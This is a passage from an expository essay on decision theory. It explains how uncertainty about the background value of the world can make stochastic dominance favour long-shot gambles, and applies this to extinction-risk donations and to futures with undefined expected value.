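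A variant of the pointer example illustrates the conflict. Suppose a remote galaxy contains 2, 4, 8 or more lives, and option 1 saves exactly as many. Option 2 has the same possible results, except that it costs one life, and it saves many lives when the galaxy contains few and few when it contains many. If we leave out the galaxy's lives, option 1 is better at every level. If we include them, option 1 leads to totals of 4, 8, 16 and so on, while option 2 leads to 5, 9, 17 and so on, with the same probabilities. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and keeps counting lives without limit must accept that including the galaxy reverses the choice.

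A defender of recklessness can restrict separability to finite cases. Russell found that the restricted principles support recklessness when combined with stronger versions of the other assumptions, but that the remaining consistent views are all very strange. In finite cases, the remote-galaxy argument is therefore a good reason to prefer valuing lives in proportion to their number over bounded utility, but a much weaker reason to be reckless in some other way.

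### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Nobody knows how much value the rest of the world contains, and this uncertainty can lead people with different attitudes to risk to make the same choice. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proved that enough uncertainty about things the choice doesn't affect can make an option with a higher expected value stochastically dominate its alternative. Everyone who accepts stochastic dominance must then choose that option, including people with bounded utility.

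The result needs several conditions:

- The agent cares about the total value in the world, which is the sum of a part she affects and a background she doesn't.
- Her uncertainty about the background is independent of how her options turn out.
- The range of plausible background values is wide compared with what is at stake.
- The background has heavy enough tails, so that extreme totals don't become improbable too quickly.

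Suppose a rescuer can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Without a background, neither option dominates, because the certain option has a better chance of saving at least one life and the gamble has a better chance of saving at least two. Now suppose the probability density of the background total falls by a factor of e for every 1,000 lives above or below its middle value.

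| Total value of at least | Chance with one life saved for certain | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −2,000 | 93.240% | 93.276% |
| 0 | 50.050% | 50.316% |
| 2,000 | 6.774% | 6.883% |

The gamble now has the better chance of reaching any given level, including levels not in the table. One extra life brings the total up to a level only if the background falls short of it by less than one life, while a thousand extra lives do so if the background falls short by anything up to a thousand. For a total of 0, the second kind of shortfall is about 630 times as likely as the first, which more than makes up for the gamble's 1% chance of success.

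If the density falls by a factor of e for every s lives, a chance p of saving V lives dominates saving c lives for certain exactly when

p × (1 − e^(−V/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−c/s).

This is also the condition under which someone with exponential utility and a risk aversion of 1/s accepts the gamble. The wider the background, the closer the condition comes to a simple comparison of expected values, so even a very cautious person may have to accept ordinary risks. In Pettigrew's example, someone takes 30 units over an even chance of 100. If the units are part of the world's total and s is 100, the even chance dominates, so Buchak's theory no longer permits taking the 30.

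The condition about tails matters because the gamble never dominates when the background is bell-shaped, however wide it is. If the standard deviation is 1,000 lives, the certain option has the better chance of avoiding totals more than about ten standard deviations below the middle. Totals that low have a probability of roughly one in 10^23, but stochastic dominance requires the gamble to do at least as well at every level. Whether the rescuer must gamble can therefore depend on the shape of the distribution's far tails, about which nobody has any evidence.

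### Why some long shots stay optional

The left side of the condition cannot exceed p, however large V is. If p is less than 1 − e^(−c/s), or roughly c/s, no number of lives will make the gamble dominate. In the example, this threshold is about one in 1,000, so the rescuer may refuse a one-in-a-million chance of saving any finite number of people. The certain option doesn't dominate the gamble, so stochastic dominance permits either choice.

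Unlike the thresholds that Buffon and Monton proposed, this one depends on what the person would give up, falls as background uncertainty becomes wider, and doesn't tell anyone to treat a probability as zero. Tarsney presents it as a principled line between ordinary choices and those that resemble Pascal's mugging. He acknowledges that it seems implausible at first that what someone must do could depend on uncertainty about things their choice doesn't affect.

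The same uncertainty is a problem for a person who wants both to refuse long shots and to ignore distant events. The rescuer might prefer saving one life for certain to the 1% chance of saving 1,000, whatever the background total turned out to be. But while the total is unknown, stochastic dominance requires taking the gamble. The rescuer then knows that learning the total, whatever it is, would reverse this judgement. Wilkinson argues that people who reject recklessness may be forced into such judgements.

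They can avoid it by letting background facts affect their choice. With bounded utility, for instance, the rescuer would prefer the gamble for some background totals and the certain life for others. Reckless people also face a problem. In the St Petersburg exchange, the woman would swap her winnings for a fresh ticket whatever they turned out to be, although beforehand she had no reason to prefer the fresh ticket. Russell used this kind of case to show that recklessness conflicts with the general principle behind Wilkinson's argument, which forbids judgements that one knows one would reverse on learning more.

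### One person's lifespan

Tarsney's result is little help to the devil's victim if she cares only about how long she lives. Each ticket determines how much longer she will live, and she knows how long she has already lived, so there is no large, uncertain number of years to add to every outcome. An afterlife of unknown length could provide one, but in the story she knows that there isn't an afterlife. Stochastic dominance therefore requires none of the devil's trades, since each new ticket has a slightly lower chance of giving her any extra time than the one she gives up.

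The answer changes if she values her years only as part of all the happy years in the universe, though few people think about their own survival this way. Suppose the probability density of the unknown background total falls by a factor of e for every 10^16 years. Each of the devil's first 17 trades then gives her a ticket that stochastically dominates the one before, so she must accept them. They leave her with a 98.3% chance of 10^17 years. The other 49,983 trades are optional, because the prize is by then too large compared with the background for dominance to require them.

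The remote-galaxy objection is also weaker for a single lifespan. A woman's interest in another century can reasonably depend on whether she has already lived for thirty years or thirty thousand. A limit on the value of her own life is therefore easier to defend than a limit on the value of other people's lives.

### Small reductions in extinction risk

The result bears on real decisions for someone who counts everyone's lives. Tarsney's monograph applies it to a donor who could spend $3,500 either on the most cost-effective public health programmes, where it would save about one life, or on preventing human extinction.

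Forecasters with good records put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 1%. If engineered diseases account for a tenth of that risk, and $250 billion would reduce their share by 1%, then a $3,500 donation lowers the total risk by 1.4 × 10^-13. If humanity survives, ten billion people could live in each century for a billion years, or 10^17 people in all. On these figures, the donation saves about 14,000 lives on average.

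Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that survival this century would secure such a long future. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% in every century, humanity could expect about a hundred more centuries and 10^12 more lives. The donation would then save only 0.14 lives on average, which is worse than saving one for certain. Tarsney replies that it would be overconfident to put the chance that the danger will pass below 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of 10^17 lives raises the average to about 14. But this reply relies on a small probability of an enormous benefit, so it won't persuade someone who refuses to act on such small probabilities.

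Under stochastic dominance, events outside the agent's influence might change the choice. People are very unsure how many humans and other animals have lived and how good their lives were. Tarsney puts the uncertainty in the billions of lives for past humans alone, and including other animals makes it much larger. He calculates that, if the background distribution has suitable tails, the threshold is roughly the certain benefit divided by the distribution's interquartile range, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. If that range is worth 10^14 human lives, the threshold for saving one life for certain is about 10^-14. Tarsney also assumes at least a one-in-a-hundred chance that humanity, if it survives, realises most of its potential.

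| Estimate of what the money can do | Reduction in risk from $3,500 | Chance of securing a vast future |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion cuts the risk from engineered diseases by 1% | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 1.4 × 10^-15 |
| $100 billion cuts the total risk by one percentage point | 3.5 × 10^-10 | 3.5 × 10^-12 |
| A 1% chance that the second estimate is right | 3.5 × 10^-12 | 3.5 × 10^-14 |

The more cautious estimate falls short of the threshold, but even a 1% chance that the optimistic estimate is right is enough to pass it. Tarsney concludes that preventing extinction very probably dominates, and that any reasonable decision theory should therefore favor it, even one that permits people to refuse long shots in principle. He thinks the same reasoning applies to more ordinary small probabilities, such as that of one vote deciding a national election.

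Stochastic dominance permits you to refuse some sacrifices that maximising expected value might require. At any moment, you might be carrying a new disease that could wipe out humanity, without symptoms. To maximise expected value, you might have to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work. But the reduction in risk is so small compared with the personal burden that it probably falls below the threshold for requiring these precautions, so stochastic dominance permits you to go out for dinner.

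These conclusions depend on an impartial theory that adds up the value of every life, human and animal, and they are sensitive to figures that nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand. They also make the choice depend on the distant past again. If biologists discovered how many animals had ever lived and how well, the background uncertainty would narrow and the threshold would rise. A donor who had been required to help prevent extinction might then be free to save one life for certain instead. People who reject bounded utility because it makes moral choices depend on Egyptology have the same reason to object here.

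### A future with no expected value

The calculations about extinction assume that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that it plausibly doesn't, even if every possible future contains finite value.

Wilkinson imagines that humanity spreads into isolated clusters, such as groups of galaxies that the expansion of the universe has separated for ever. Each cluster may found new ones or die out. The total value is roughly proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, and it may be positive or negative, because future lives could be happy or miserable. In a simplified version, which Wilkinson calls the Aquila game, the probability density of a total value v is

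a/(b + |v| × √|v|), where a and b are positive constants.

For large v, the chance of doing better than v is inversely proportional to the square root of v, so doing better than 100v is a tenth as likely as doing better than v. Outcomes between v and 4v contribute about 2a√v to the expected value, and each successive fourfold range contributes twice as much as the one before. The good outcomes therefore add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

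Giving this model any probability above zero leaves the overall expected value undefined. This holds even for the many people who will doubt the model because growth might have to stop or some catastrophe might destroy every cluster at once. Expected value theory alone then can't rank any of a person's options, so it doesn't imply that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or that two breakfast cereals with the same effects on the future are equally good.

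Wilkinson's repair resembles trimming the tails. To compare two options, one lines up their outcomes from worst to best and takes the difference between them at each percentile. One then cuts a share ε of the probability from each end, adds up the remaining differences, and sees what happens as ε shrinks towards zero:

relative value = limit, as ε → 0, of ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP,

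where v_A(P) is the outcome of option A at percentile P. If A is the same as B except that it saves a life worth s, the difference is s at every percentile, so A is better by s. Because the cut shrinks to nothing, this rule agrees with expected value theory wherever that theory gives an answer. It doesn't protect anyone from recklessness, as a fixed cut would.

Saving a child doesn't require the repair, because stochastic dominance already favors it. The repair matters mainly when a choice changes humanity's chance of survival. If good futures are more likely than equally bad ones, each halving of the cut roughly doubles the measured advantage of a higher chance of survival, so that advantage eventually outweighs any fixed benefit. Any increase in that chance, however small, is then better than saving any finite number of people today. Wilkinson accepts that this is surprising and suspects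 that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid it.

The rule also violates independence, and one could object that cutting equal shares from both ends is arbitrary. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts assign every symmetrical gamble the value at its centre. The rule might also fail under more complicated models of the future, and he thinks there may then be a compelling argument for being sensitive to risk. Bounded utility, for example, gives each of these futures a definite expected utility, but whether it favors the child or the survival of humanity may depend on how many happy lives there have already been.
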